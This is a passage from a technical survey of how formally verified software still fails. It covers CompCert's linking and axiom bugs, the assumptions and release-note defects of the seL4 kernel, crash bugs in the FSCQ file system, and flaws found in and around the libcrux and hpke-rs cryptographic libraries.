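Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which he set to inline many function calls. He found no wrong code from CompCert. However, he also tested GCC and Clang with their optimisers off, and they did almost as well, with one GCC error in the two million programs. Regehr's case for CompCert was that it produces faster code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation, and that they would miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on.

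Leroy replied that Csmith had also helped him when support for 64-bit integers added new cases throughout the compiler. Csmith found several that he had missed, where CompCert stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows the compiler to stop, so proving it would not have revealed the missing cases.

### Two files compiled separately

Until 2016, CompCert's theorem covered only complete programs in a single file. Real C programs usually consist of many files, which the compiler translates one at a time and a linker joins together. CompCert could be used this way, but nobody had proved that the result was right.

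Kang and colleagues set out to prove it for version 2.4. For source files s₁ to sₙ and the assembly files t₁ to tₙ that CompCert makes from them, they wanted

Behav(s₁ ∘ … ∘ sₙ) ⊇ Behav(t₁ ∘ … ∘ tₙ)

where ∘ stands for linking. For 13 of the 19 passes this was easy, because translating the files and then linking them gives the same result as linking first and then translating. The other six passes use information about the rest of the program. There, Kang and colleagues had to show that CompCert becomes more cautious, never less, when it analyses one file instead of the whole program. They found an analysis for which this was false.

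A page that the group published at Seoul National University gives an example in two files. Without its routine lines, the first file, `a.c`, is:

```
int x;
extern int* const xptr;
int main() {
    x = 1;
    *xptr = 0;
    printf("%d\n", x + x);
}
```

The second, `b.c`, is:

```
extern int x;
int* const xptr = &x;
```

The word `extern` marks a variable that another file may define, and `const` marks one that the program may not change once it has a value. In `b.c`, the pointer `xptr` gets the address of `x`. The line `*xptr = 0` in `a.c` therefore sets `x` to 0, and the program should print 0.

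CompCert 2.4 compiled `a.c` without access to `b.c`. Its value analysis, which computes what each variable can contain, treated `xptr` as uninitialised because `a.c` gives it no value and `const` rules out a later assignment. An uninitialised pointer cannot point to `x`, so the analysis determined that `x` was still 1 on the last line. The optimiser replaced `x + x` with 2, and the program printed 2.

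For a program in a single file, this reasoning is sound. No other file can give `xptr` a value, so writing through it is undefined behaviour and the compiler may produce any code. The old theorem was true, but it covered only single-file programs, and people often compile C programs from several files. The incomplete specification therefore hid a bug in verified code, as in the stream library that Lim and colleagues constructed. Version 2.5 fixed the bug by making the analysis ignore `const` on `extern` variables, and version 2.7, in June 2016, extended the official theorem to separately compiled files.

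The other bug the group found also affects programs in a single file. Some processors cannot convert a floating-point number to a 64-bit integer in one step, so CompCert calls a helper function from its library. An unverified OCaml function, `get_helpers`, looked up these helpers. Part of an axiom was that the source program never defined a helper itself, but `get_helpers` did not check this, so the axiom was false.

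To show the effect, Kang and colleagues wrote a program with its own version of the helper `__i64_dtos` that always returned 3. When the program converted 5.0 to an integer, it printed 3. They concede that C permits this result, because it reserves such names for the compiler and a program that uses one has undefined behaviour. The axiom was still wrong, and Leroy's team removed the need for it by replacing `get_helpers` with a function written and proved in Coq.

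Csmith was unlikely to find either problem. Yang and colleagues described it as generating each test as one self-contained program, which is the case the old theorem covered, and it did not generate floating-point code. Kang and colleagues found both bugs because they could not prove a stronger theorem. Their work took less than two person-months and lengthened the proof by only 2 or 3 percent.

The new theorem covers only files compiled by CompCert, possibly with different optimisation settings. It does not cover programs that combine CompCert's output with hand-written assembly or with libraries from another compiler. An earlier project had proved a result that covers such combinations for much of CompCert, but the work took about ten person-months and more than doubled the size of each pass.

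### What users still have to trust

Monniaux and Boulmé reviewed everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof. They covered the official releases and two extended versions. One of these, CompCert-KVX, adds optimisations and support for the KVX processor.

Monniaux and Boulmé began with Coq's proof checker. Coq users rarely write proofs in full. They use commands called tactics to construct the proof, and a smaller program called the kernel checks the result. A faulty tactic can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass, so only the kernel and a few routines around it have to be trusted. The kernel has had bugs, and Monniaux and Boulmé quote an estimate that people have found one critical bug a year in Coq on average.

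Some of these bugs affected the check that every function terminates. Coq needs this check because a function that calls itself forever never has to produce a result of its declared type. With the check switched off, a user can declare that such a function returns a proof of a false statement, and so prove that statement in three lines. Other bugs affected the rules that keep types from containing one another in paradoxical ways, or the fast evaluators that Coq uses for long calculations. One evaluator bug let users prove a falsehood with a type that had more than 255 constructors, or basic forms.

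Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that any of this has affected CompCert. Its developers have not switched off the termination check anywhere, and since 2019 anyone can recheck the whole proof with Coq's separate checker. For a kernel bug to do harm, a developer would have to trigger it by accident, fail to notice, and so prove correct an optimisation that goes wrong too rarely for tests to reveal it. Donaldson, who has spent years testing such tools, is also not fully convinced that their bugs pose a real danger. The argument is persuasive when the developers want a correct compiler, but it would be much weaker for a proof whose author was trying to get past the checker.

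Users have to trust both Coq's extractor, which translates CompCert's Coq code into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler, which turns that into a program. CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so few other users would expose its faults. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extractor bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code.

Bugs can also enter through the axioms CompCert uses to call OCaml code from Coq, even if those axioms are logically consistent. For example, if an axiom states that a function returns at least 3 but the OCaml function returns 0, Coq will accept proofs of statements that are false when the program runs. A subtler problem is that a Coq function always returns the same result for the same argument, whereas an OCaml function can count its calls and return a new number each time. Coq can then accept a proof that two calls return the same result when they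 return different results in the running program.

CompCert mostly avoids these problems by assuming little about outside code. For example, its register allocator, which chooses the values to keep in the processor's fast storage, is unverified OCaml, but verified code checks its choices. By 2022, CompCert no longer had any axioms about how outside functions behave, including the kind that Kang and colleagues had found.

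The formal semantics of C has to match a standard written in English, and nobody can prove that it does. Monniaux and Boulmé also point out that two formal semantics of C can differ. Gernot Heiser, who leads the design of the seL4 kernel, gave this as a reason not to rely on CompCert. His team's proofs use their own semantics of C in a different prover, and the team could not be certain that it rested on the same assumptions as CompCert's.

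The assembly semantics omits many details of the processor. It treats a pointer as a block of memory plus a position in it, while on the real processor a pointer is only a number. It does not define what the upper half of a 64-bit register contains after the program stores a 32-bit value there, so each back end's developers must keep this consistent by hand. It also assumes that a request for more memory always succeeds, which could in theory justify removing a program's check for failure. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation in CompCert that does so.

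The last unverified steps are expanding, printing, assembling and linking. Expansion replaces a single step in the verified compiler's output, such as "copy this block of memory", with the several instructions that carry it out. Printing has to choose the right text for each of a large number of instructions. For some processors, AbsInt sells a tool called Valex that compares the finished binary with CompCert's output.

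### The bugs they list

Monniaux and Boulmé traced many of the known faults to particular changes in the source code:

| What went wrong | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The size of an array depended on the wrong one of two variables with the same name | C front end | An array of 3 bytes instead of 4 |
| Some instructions that multiply and add in one step had their arguments in the wrong order | Printing | Wrong code |
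| "nand" came out as "and" (CompCert-KVX) | Printing | Wrong code |
| A memory copy mishandled cases in which two of its registers were the same | Expansion | Wrong code on four processor families |
| A memory copy did not check alignment (64-bit ARM) | Expansion | The assembler rejected the code |
| The code that reserves stack memory was faulty (CompCert-KVX) | Expansion | Harmless except with very large stack frames or many parameters |
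| The model omitted registers that some steps overwrite | Assembly semantics | No wrong code so far |
| The model assumed that certain loads from invalid addresses return 0 (CompCert-KVX) | Assembly semantics | No wrong code reported |

The printing bugs survived because the multiply-and-add instructions they affect are rare. CompCert selects these instructions only when a programmer asks for them by name. Random testing found the "nand" bug.

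The overwritten registers are a dormant fault of the kind that Fonseca and colleagues showed in IronFleet. Some steps used the register that holds a function's return address as scratch space, and the model omitted this. It did no harm because CompCert first saved the return address to memory. Some compilers skip this step in functions that call no other functions. If someone had added that optimisation to CompCert for 64-bit ARM or RISC-V, its compiled functions would have returned to the wrong place, "though all proofs would go through".

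AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) lists two more faults in the assembly semantics. One concerned the meaning of register 0 in certain PowerPC memory instructions, and the other concerned a flag that x86 processors set when they compare floating-point numbers. The release notes describe the generated code as correct in both cases but "proved correct against the wrong specification". Presumably the developers knew how the processors behaved when they chose the instructions, but made mistakes when they wrote the semantics. Testing the compiled programs would not have exposed these mistakes, because the programs worked.

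Monniaux and Boulmé conclude that the most error-prone part of CompCert is the end of the back end, which expands and prints instructions. They blame tedious code with many cases, a lack of systematic tests, and the need to keep the model of each step in one file consistent with its expansion in another. They recommend mostly ordinary engineering, including testing every case and moving the choice between cases into verified code so that each remaining step is simple. Above all, they want developers to check the assembly semantics and calling conventions against real machines.

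They add that researchers have put much effort into eliminating axioms and the extractor, which had caused none of the bugs they found. They overlook the false axiom in version 2.4, although C does not allow the only program known to expose it. Their statement that no problem was in the verified parts also needs qualifying, because the value analysis in version 2.4 was verified and met its specification but still produced wrong code for linked files, including the program that printed 2.

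### Fixes from 2023 to 2026

Later release notes show much the same pattern. The CompCert website describes version 3.13, from July 2023, as fixing minor issues in the unverified front end. According to AbsInt's *CompCert 3.13*, one was that the compiler sometimes ignored `_Noreturn`, which marks functions that never return. Oversized numbers in instructions were still a concern that autumn, when AbsInt's *CompCert Release 23.10* (2023) changed where constants are placed in the code to avoid excessively large offsets.

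AbsInt's *CompCert Release 24.10* (2024) lists a change that is harder to interpret, a more conservative analysis of whether two pointers are equal. The old analysis may not have been conservative enough, like the value analysis in 2015, or the developers may only have wanted a wider safety margin. The release notes present the change as an improvement and do not mention any wrong code. The same release fixed a false alarm in Valex.

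Version 3.17, from February 2026, fixed another implicit conversion bug in the front end, 15 years after Yang and colleagues reported one. A `switch` statement in C compares a value with a list of cases, and the compiler must first convert each case to the value's type. If the value is an unsigned 32-bit number, a case of −1 should match 4,294,967,295. According to AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, CompCert had not been doing this conversion properly. The release also fixed small errors in the code that evaluates constant expressions during compilation, and stopped CompCert from generating some memory instructions that 64-bit ARM processors do not support. An assembler would probably have rejected those instructions, as it rejected the PowerPC offsets in 2011.

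The notes usually give each bug a single line and seldom state whether a compiled program ever went wrong.

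## The seL4 kernel and the FSCQ file system

An operating-system kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault anywhere in it can damage every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few essential jobs, such as scheduling, memory protection and passing messages, and leaves device drivers to ordinary programs. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished proving its C code correct in July 2009. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote in *seL4* that, as far as they knew, this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The title slide of their talk read "0 bugs", with an asterisk leading to "conditions apply".

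### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what each system call does. The executable specification describes how the kernel does it, including every data structure. A tool generated its 13,000 lines from a Haskell prototype that the designers could run on a simulated processor. The team then wrote the third level, 8,700 lines of C, by hand, because they wanted to tune it for speed and Haskell's runtime system is much bigger than the kernel.

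The scheduler, which chooses the next thread (running program) to get the processor, shows how the levels differ. The abstract specification lets it pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification requires it to search a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take turns among threads of equal priority. The C code does the same with pointers and arrays.

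Two refinement proofs connect the levels. If M_A, M_E and M_C are the abstract, executable and C versions, the team proved that

M_E refines M_A, and M_C refines M_E,

from which it follows that M_C refines M_A. For each proof they defined a relation R between the states of the two versions, for example between a tree of access rights in the abstract version and the linked list that stores it in the executable one. They then showed that whenever two states are related and the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version can take a step that leads to a related state. Repeating this argument covers runs of any length. User programs appear in the model as something that may change any memory they can reach in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs too.

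Refinement only limits what the kernel may do, so a scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the abstract specification and never run a program. The executable specification rules this out. A reader checking that higher-priority threads run first therefore has to read the executable specification, which is longer, although the abstract one is officially the main specification.

### What the proofs changed

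Klein and colleagues recorded the changes that each proof required:

| Proof | What changed | Changes | Share that corrected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable refines abstract | Abstract specification | About 300 | About half of these 500 |
| Executable refines abstract | Executable specification | About 200 | |
| C refines executable | C code | 198 | 144, or 73 percent |
| C refines executable | Both specifications | 78 | 34 exposed limits that the specifications had left out |

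About 250 of the first 500 changes corrected errors in the algorithms or the design, and the others made the proofs easier. The records do not show how many of the errors were in the abstract specification. Most were missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant on the kernel's data partway through an operation, or overly strong assumptions about the running kernel.

The 34 limits are more clearly specification faults. One was the maximum size of the numbers that identify address spaces. Without such a limit, a specification requires more than the C code can do, so the proof fails. A missing requirement like exactly-once execution in IronFleet would not have made the proof fail.

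The bugs in the C code were mostly simple mistakes, such as typos, misreadings of the specification and places the programmers forgot to update. On ARM processors, for example, the interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel checked for that value, but one place checked for `NULL`, which is zero. Many of these mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

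Student projects and a port to x86 processors had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the C proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144. However, the earlier use was not a systematic test campaign, and a tool like Csmith might have narrowed the gap. The executable specification had been tested more than the C code, but the first proof still found a surprising number of typos in it.

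Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that fixing implementation bugs is one kind of change that no longer occurs once a kernel is verified. They also reported that seL4 could pass a message in 224 processor cycles, using a hand-tuned "fastpath" that the proof did not yet cover. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the team verified the fastpath, they found a few defects in rare cases. The extra checks that fixed these defects increased the time to 259 cycles, and further tuning reduced it to 227. The claim about bug fixes can still be true of the verified code, but the 224-cycle figure came from unverified code that had bugs.

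### From C to the binary

A proof about C code does not rule out errors in the compiler, the linker or the team's mathematical definition of C. The team first tried CompCert, a verified compiler, but the seL4 kernel it produced crashed. Their linker scripts, which arrange the compiled code in memory, relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. They fixed this easily, but the kernel also deliberately turns integers into pointers, for example when it handles page tables (the tables that assign memory to programs). As the team understood it, CompCert's definition of C does not allow this, so CompCert's theorem would not apply even though the compiled code worked.

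Instead, they compared the finished binary with their own definition of C. One tool turns each function's ARM instructions into a logical formula, using a model of the processor that other researchers had tested extensively against real chips. Another tool converts that formula and the C function into a common form, and two automatic provers try to show that the binary version refines the C version. With moderate optimisation by GCC 4.5.1, this worked for every function in the original proof. With the stronger setting that the team normally used, it worked for 214 of 266 functions in 2014. Most of the rest contained hardware operations to which the team's C definition assigned no meaning, and 13 failed because of shortcomings in the tool.

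This work found no real compiler bugs, but it did find small differences between the team's definition of C and the compiler's, none of which had caused wrong behaviour. Users now have to trust the comparison tool and the processor model instead of the whole compiler, which leaves them with less to trust.

### The list of conditions

seL4 exists in many configurations for different processors and features, and each proof applies only to some of them. seL4 labels features by whether they have no proof, a proof of functional correctness, an added proof of integrity (programs cannot change what they have no right to change), or all of these and a proof about information flow. Someone who wants to know about a particular function can look at the single C file that the build system assembles for the chosen configuration. According to the forum thread *Which code is verified?*, every function in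 that file has a proof, carries an explicit assumption or never runs as part of the kernel.

The assumptions cover the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, the hardware and devices that write to memory on their own. The seL4 project's list gives more detail on three of them:

- **Caches and address translation.** Processors keep copies of recently used memory in caches, and copies of page-table entries in a buffer called the TLB. The kernel has to tell the processor when to flush these copies. The proof assumes that these operations work and do not otherwise affect the kernel.
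- **The kernel's own memory accesses.** The kernel reaches its memory through the same translation hardware that it controls. The team worked out by hand which conditions make this safe and then proved them. The proof checker cannot tell whether they forgot a condition, and the list concedes that "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".
- **Devices.** A program that drives a device with direct memory access can overwrite the kernel, so it has to be verified as well. On some processors, even a write to a read-only device register may halt the system.

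Real hardware has already contradicted the model, which assumes that an interrupt never arrives once the kernel has masked it (switched it off). Under that assumption, code to handle such an interrupt is unnecessary, and a developer could remove it. Klein and colleagues often observed masked interrupts arriving on one development board. They proposed adding the faulty behaviour to the model, which would let them prove that the kernel raises an alarm.

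### Defects in the assumptions and the unverified configurations

Recent release notes list several serious defects. seL4 (2024) describes those in version 13.0.0, seL4 (2025) those in version 14.0.0 and seL4 (2026) those in version 16.0.0:

| What went wrong | Fixed in | Where the defect lay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interrupt for a virtual processor with no thread crashed the kernel | 13.0.0 | Unverified multicore configuration on Arm | Not stated |
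| A cache operation on a page that was not writable crashed the kernel | 13.0.0 | Unverified configuration on 64-bit Arm | Not stated |
| The kernel cleared memory in the cache but not in RAM, so some reads returned old contents | 13.0.0 | Cache handling on Arm | Not stated |
| Faulty records of virtual processors crashed the kernel | 14.0.0 | Unverified configuration on x86 | An outside user, Mathieu Mirmont of Neutrality, reported it and supplied the fix |
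| A cache operation on a page that was no longer mapped crashed the kernel | 16.0.0 | An assumption, including in verified configurations on 32-bit Arm | Not stated |
| One thread could overwrite another's value in a processor register | 16.0.0 | An assumption, including in verified Arm configurations | Not stated |
| A malicious virtual machine and its manager could run their own code inside the kernel | 16.0.0 | Unverified configuration on x86 | Not stated |

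According to the notes for version 16.0.0, the team found a number of that release's issues while proving a newer variant of the kernel, but the notes do not identify which ones.

The cache crash on 32-bit Arm matters most here, because it affected verified configurations in every earlier version. Klein and colleagues had written that the kernel could never crash as long as the assumptions held. One assumption was that cache operations do not disturb the kernel, which is false when the operation targets a page that is no longer mapped. A thread with enough authority could stop the whole system by mapping a page, removing the page table beneath it and then requesting a cache operation on that page. The two standard frameworks for building systems on seL4 do not give their components this authority.

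By the rule of repair from the sorting service, this is a bug in the kernel, which failed to check whether the page was still mapped. The hardware model hid the bug. Two years earlier, the notes for version 13.0.0 had described a similar crash on 64-bit Arm and listed 32-bit Arm as unaffected, which was correct for that operation. A reviewer who suspected the assumption itself and tried every cache operation on every kind of page might have found both crashes.

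Outside reviewers have also examined these parts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, on the Cortex-A9 processor, seL4 used TLB instructions that the manufacturer documents only for the Cortex-A8. The developers concluded that Cortex-A9 chips had ignored the instructions. In the same release, they stopped programs on RISC-V processors from accessing the registers that control the kernel's timer interrupts.

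Another defect is harder to classify. The kernel sometimes undid changes that a virtual machine manager had made to timer registers. Alison Felizzi found this defect, and Ryan Barry found it independently during the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm. If the proof of functional correctness already covered that code, either the specification or an assumption about the registers must have allowed the kernel to lose the changes. The notes for version 14.0.0 do not include enough detail to tell which.

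### Time, secrets and the processor

A functional specification relates the state before an operation to the state after it, and neither state includes how long the operation takes. Klein and colleagues proved that every seL4 system call ends, but not how soon. The team's first analysis of the longest possible delays later gave about one second, which is far too long for a real-time system, even though the proof of functional correctness was true. They redesigned parts of the kernel and reduced the longest system call to a calculated 436 microseconds on their test board.

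Timing can also leak secrets. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws. To save time, a processor runs instructions before determining whether the program will reach them, and discards the results if it doesn't. In a Spectre attack, the discarded instructions read a secret and then load from a memory address that depends on it. The processor restores its registers, but the contents of that address stay in the cache. The attacker measures which address now loads quickly and infers the secret.

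The leak does not appear in seL4's model, because the model contains neither caches nor clocks, and the registers and memory contain what the specification requires. To forbid the leak, a specification would have to describe when memory responds, and manufacturers document little of what determines that. Even in their analysis of delays, Klein and colleagues had to assume the worst case for many instructions because the documentation gave their timing only as a range.

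The team had nevertheless proved a theorem about confidentiality years before these disclosures. They divided the system into partitions and specified which ones could send information to which others. To show that partition P learns nothing it shouldn't, they compared two runs. The starting states look the same to P and to any running partition that may send information to P, but can differ everywhere else. After each run takes one step, the resulting states must still look the same to P. The theorem extends this to runs of any length.

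The existing specification was too loose to guarantee confidentiality. Suppose it lets the kernel choose either 0 or 1 for a variable that partition P can read. A kernel that copies another partition's secret bit into that variable refines the specification but reveals the secret to P. The team therefore had to make every choice that a partition could observe follow a fixed rule, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months they spent on confidentiality.

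They also had to change the kernel's scheduler. Activity in one partition could influence which partition ran next, so other partitions could learn about that activity. The new scheduler switches between partitions on a fixed timetable. While working on the proof, the team found many other channels, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. They left these in place, and the theorem assumes that users configure the system to avoid them. For instance, all interrupts except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to keep checking whether their devices need attention.

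The C code had met seL4's abstract specification since 2009, but researchers found gaps in that specification only when they tried to prove a property that users want from a secure kernel. Kang and colleagues found CompCert's linking bug in the same way. Klein and colleagues recommend proving such properties as the best way to reduce the risk that a specification doesn't match what users require.

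The confidentiality theorem covers the information that the kernel stores and handles, but not timing, as the team said in 2014. The current list of seL4 assumptions includes the assumption that the hardware model captures every relevant channel, which the developers say they know is false. Meltdown and Spectre did not refute the theorem, but they showed that an attacker could exploit the excluded channels on ordinary computers. This matters to anyone who had read "confidentiality" without the conditions.

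### FSCQ and what it means to survive a crash

A file system must keep its data consistent even if the power fails at an arbitrary moment. This is difficult because disks hold recent writes in temporary memory and may store them in a different order. FSCQ, a file system from MIT, has a machine-checked proof that covers such crashes. *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System* (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) adds a crash condition to the usual precondition and postcondition, describing every state in which a crash may leave the disk. The paper also specifies the recovery program that runs after a restart, and allows for further crashes during recovery.

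For an operation that changes two disk blocks, a and b, the specification amounts to this:

```
before:                      a = old1, b = old2
after a normal return:       a = new1, b = new2
after a crash and recovery:  a = old1, b = old2
                         or  a = new1, b = new2
```

If an operation changes two disk blocks, a crash must not leave one new and the other old. FSCQ ensures this by writing changes to a log first. If a crash interrupts the renaming of a file, the file has either its old name or its new one afterward, never both or neither. FSCQ's disk model includes delayed and reordered writes, so the proof had to account for the kind of disk behaviour that Verdi's developers overlooked in their shim.

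A file system that is "crash-safe" in this sense can still lose a program's latest changes in a crash, because file systems delay writes for speed. A program that needs its data to be safe calls `fsync` or `fdatasync` and waits for it to return. `fdatasync` saves a file's contents and whatever is needed to read them back, such as the file's length, but may skip details like the time of the last change. In 2017 the MIT group published a faster successor to FSCQ with a specification of what these two calls guarantee.

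The developers wrote the verified part in Coq and translated it automatically into Haskell. Unverified code connects the result to Linux.

### The data that fdatasync lost

Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, searched file systems for crash bugs with two tools, ACE and CrashMonkey. They had studied 26 bugs from the previous five years and noticed that most needed only a few operations on a small, new file system, followed by a crash right after a call such as `fsync`. ACE therefore systematically generates short sequences of operations, up to a fixed limit. CrashMonkey runs each sequence and records everything the file system sends to the disk. It then reconstructs the disk as it would be if the power had failed just after a call such as `fsync` returned, restarts the file system from it and checks that the saved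 files are intact.

The tools reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs and found ten new ones in btrfs and F2FS, two file systems in the Linux kernel. They also found a bug in FSCQ that could lose data in a crash even after a program had written it to a file and its call to `fdatasync` had returned. The cause was an optimisation in the unverified code that connects C and Haskell. Although this is a shim bug, it broke the guarantee for which people would choose a verified file system.

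Kim, Xu and colleagues (2019) later found another bug in FSCQ. In *Finding Semantic Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework*, they tested file systems with Hydra, a fuzzer that checks for crash bugs and other misbehaviour, and counted 91 new bugs, including the one in FSCQ.

CrashMonkey found no fault in FSCQ's proved code, but it did not test that code especially hard. It simulates crashes only after a saving call has returned, whereas much of FSCQ's proof concerns crashes in the middle of an operation, when some writes are on disk and others are lost. The sequences of operations it tested were also short. The tools found nothing new in ext4 and XFS either, two older Linux file systems with no such proof, so the result does not distinguish verified code from mature code that many people have used for years.

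seL4 offers a better comparison, because the same project maintains verified and unverified configurations of one kernel. None of the security-relevant defects in the three sets of release notes was a case of verified C code violating its specification. Several let an attacker crash or take over an unverified configuration, and whenever the team extended its proofs to more code, as with the fastpath and the newer variant, they found bugs there. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the unverified configurations include multicore processors and virtual machines on x86, which are hard to get right. Most of the record also comes from the developers themselves. But the bugs that the proofs exposed in newly covered code are direct evidence of what verification removes, and do not depend on how hard anyone else has looked.

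## Flaws disclosed in verified cryptographic software

Developers of cryptographic software usually start from a published standard that sets out each algorithm step by step, whereas the developers of seL4 and FSCQ had to decide for themselves what to require of a kernel or a file system. Cryptographic developers can also check their work against official test vectors, which are sample inputs with the correct outputs. *Crux, a Precise Verifier for Rust and Other Languages* (2024) notes that most basic cryptographic functions are bounded (roughly, their loops run a limited number of times) and that tools can therefore do much of the proof automatically.

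In 2026, Nadim Kobeissi reported four errors in the specifications and proofs of one verified cryptographic library, along with nine flaws in unverified code around it and in a related library. The developers dispute part of this account. Cryptographic software has precise requirements, so it should have hardly any specification bugs if such bugs came mainly from vague requirements.

### From the standard to the specification

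Several of the flaws concern ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two schemes that the US standards agency NIST chose for their resistance to attacks by quantum computers. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces and checks digital signatures. To prove that a program implements ML-KEM, someone must first rewrite NIST's pseudocode in the language of a prover. The prover cannot compare the result with NIST's document, so a copying mistake becomes part of the specification.

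In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verify 16,700 lines of Rust, including deployed parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. They describe several precautions against specification errors. They keep the Lean specification as close to the standard as they can, ideally line by line, so that a reviewer can compare the two. If the standard has a loop where Lean offers something simpler, they keep the loop and prove separately that the simpler version gives the same result.

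Their specifications are also programs, although slow ones, so they can run them on the official test vectors. In addition, they prove mathematical facts that the standard mentions. For example, ML-KEM uses the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which turns the 256 coefficients of a polynomial into 256 other numbers that are faster to multiply. According to the standard, the transform preserves multiplication, so for any polynomials f and g

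NTT(f · g) = NTT(f) ∘ NTT(g)

where ∘ is the faster multiplication. Ho and colleagues proved that the standard's pseudocode, as they had transcribed it, computes a transform with this property. A wrong index or sign in the transcription would probably have made the proof fail.

Even with these precautions, Ho and colleagues use as axioms descriptions of special processor instructions that they copied from the manufacturers' manuals. They also did not prove that the code avoids leaking secrets through timing.

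Verification against a standard can find bugs that tests miss. When Apple verified its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code this way, it found a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code that could have produced wrong output in rare cases, according to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026). Apple fixed the bug before deployment. Specifications can also be wrong, as was one that an AI agent wrote for the FrodoKEM scheme.

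### Nine flaws in unverified code

Kobeissi examined libcrux, a library of cryptographic algorithms in Rust, and hpke-rs, which implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to the holder of a public key. Both come from Cryspen, a company that specialises in high-assurance cryptography. Later versions of Kobeissi's work call the company CE Labs. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic software and has released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs, so both Kobeissi and Cryspen have an interest in the outcome.

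In the latest revision of his study, from June 2026, Kobeissi counts 13 vulnerabilities, 11 of them new. Nine were in code that no proof covered. Together with his firm's posts, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* and Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), the study describes these:

| What went wrong | Effect |
|---|---|
| A substitute for a missing processor instruction passed on the wrong arguments | Wrong hashes, and therefore wrong keys and signatures, on some ARM machines |
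| Different versions of the same code disagreed about byte order | Decryption failures in Signal, the messaging app |
| hpke-rs did not reject a shared secret consisting only of zeros | An attacker could force a predictable key |
| A message counter in hpke-rs was too small | After about 4.3 billion messages, encryption reused old nonces |
| The code for ECDSA signatures accepted two forms of each signature | Anyone could turn a valid signature into a second valid one |
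| Key generation for Ed25519 signatures fixed five bits of the random seed | 251 random bits instead of 256, which is still far too many to guess |
| A wrapper stopped the program instead of passing on an error | One malformed message crashed the process |
| The ML-DSA verifier used too high a limit for the numbers in a signature | It accepted signatures that the standard rejects |
| The ML-DSA verifier checked the wrong one of two counters | It accepted malformed signatures |

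Two of these involved a check that could never fail, like the assertion in Chapar's photo program. hpke-rs derived its nonces, numbers that must not repeat under the same encryption key, from a 32-bit counter. The code checked for overflow by comparing the counter with a value that no 32-bit number can reach, so in deployed builds the counter silently returned to zero. An ordinary test would not have sent enough messages to expose this.

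The other was the limit in the ML-DSA verifier. A signature contains a list of numbers z, and the standard requires that

‖z‖∞ < γ₁ − β

where ‖z‖∞ is the largest absolute value in the list and γ₁ and β are constants. The verifier used 2γ₁ − β instead. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, γ₁ is 131,072 and β is 78, so the limit should have been 130,994 but was 262,066. The format in which signatures arrive cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the verifier never rejected one for this reason. An honest signer never exceeds the correct limit, and tests with valid signatures would all have passed. A malicious signer could have made a signature that libcrux accepted and other software rejected.

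The build settings marked 27 ML-DSA modules for verification, mostly low-level ones such as arithmetic and encoding. They did not mark the modules that combine these parts to sign a message or check a signature.

The ECDSA entry is more debatable than the others. If the pair of numbers (r, s) is a valid ECDSA signature for a message, so is (r, n − s), where n is a fixed constant. Bitcoin rejects one of these forms because changing the signature can change a transaction's identifier, but ECDSA itself permits both. A correct specification of ECDSA would therefore allow what libcrux did.

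Most of the listed flaws have support beyond Kobeissi's own account. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reported the wrong hashes in November 2025, after the same seed had produced different keys on two machines. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), an advisory from the next month, describes the same fault. GitLab's advisory database entry *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms both faults in the ML-DSA verifier, which Cryspen fixed in March 2026. Cryspen's advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with reporting the Ed25519 flaw and the crash. *The Verification Theater* (CVE Reports, 2026) summarises another advisory on the two hpke-rs flaws. The source for the failures in Signal is Kobeissi's study.

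### Four errors in specifications and proofs

The other four flaws did not affect the running code, which was correct. Cryspen translates its Rust code into F*, a language with an automatic prover, and compares the translation with a specification also written in F*. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* describes two errors in the ML-KEM specification and one in a proof.

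The first error is in decompression. ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by rounding numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and later expands them again. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program can add half of N before it divides and then drop the remainder. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2^d, so it should add half of that, but the specification added 1,664 here as well:

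```
standard:       (3329 * y + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d
specification:  (3329 * y + 1664) / 2^d
```

If d is 1 and y is 0, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. Symbolic Software claims that the two disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses. The formulas do disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. When d is 11, they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0, but the specification was still wrong on the other 640.

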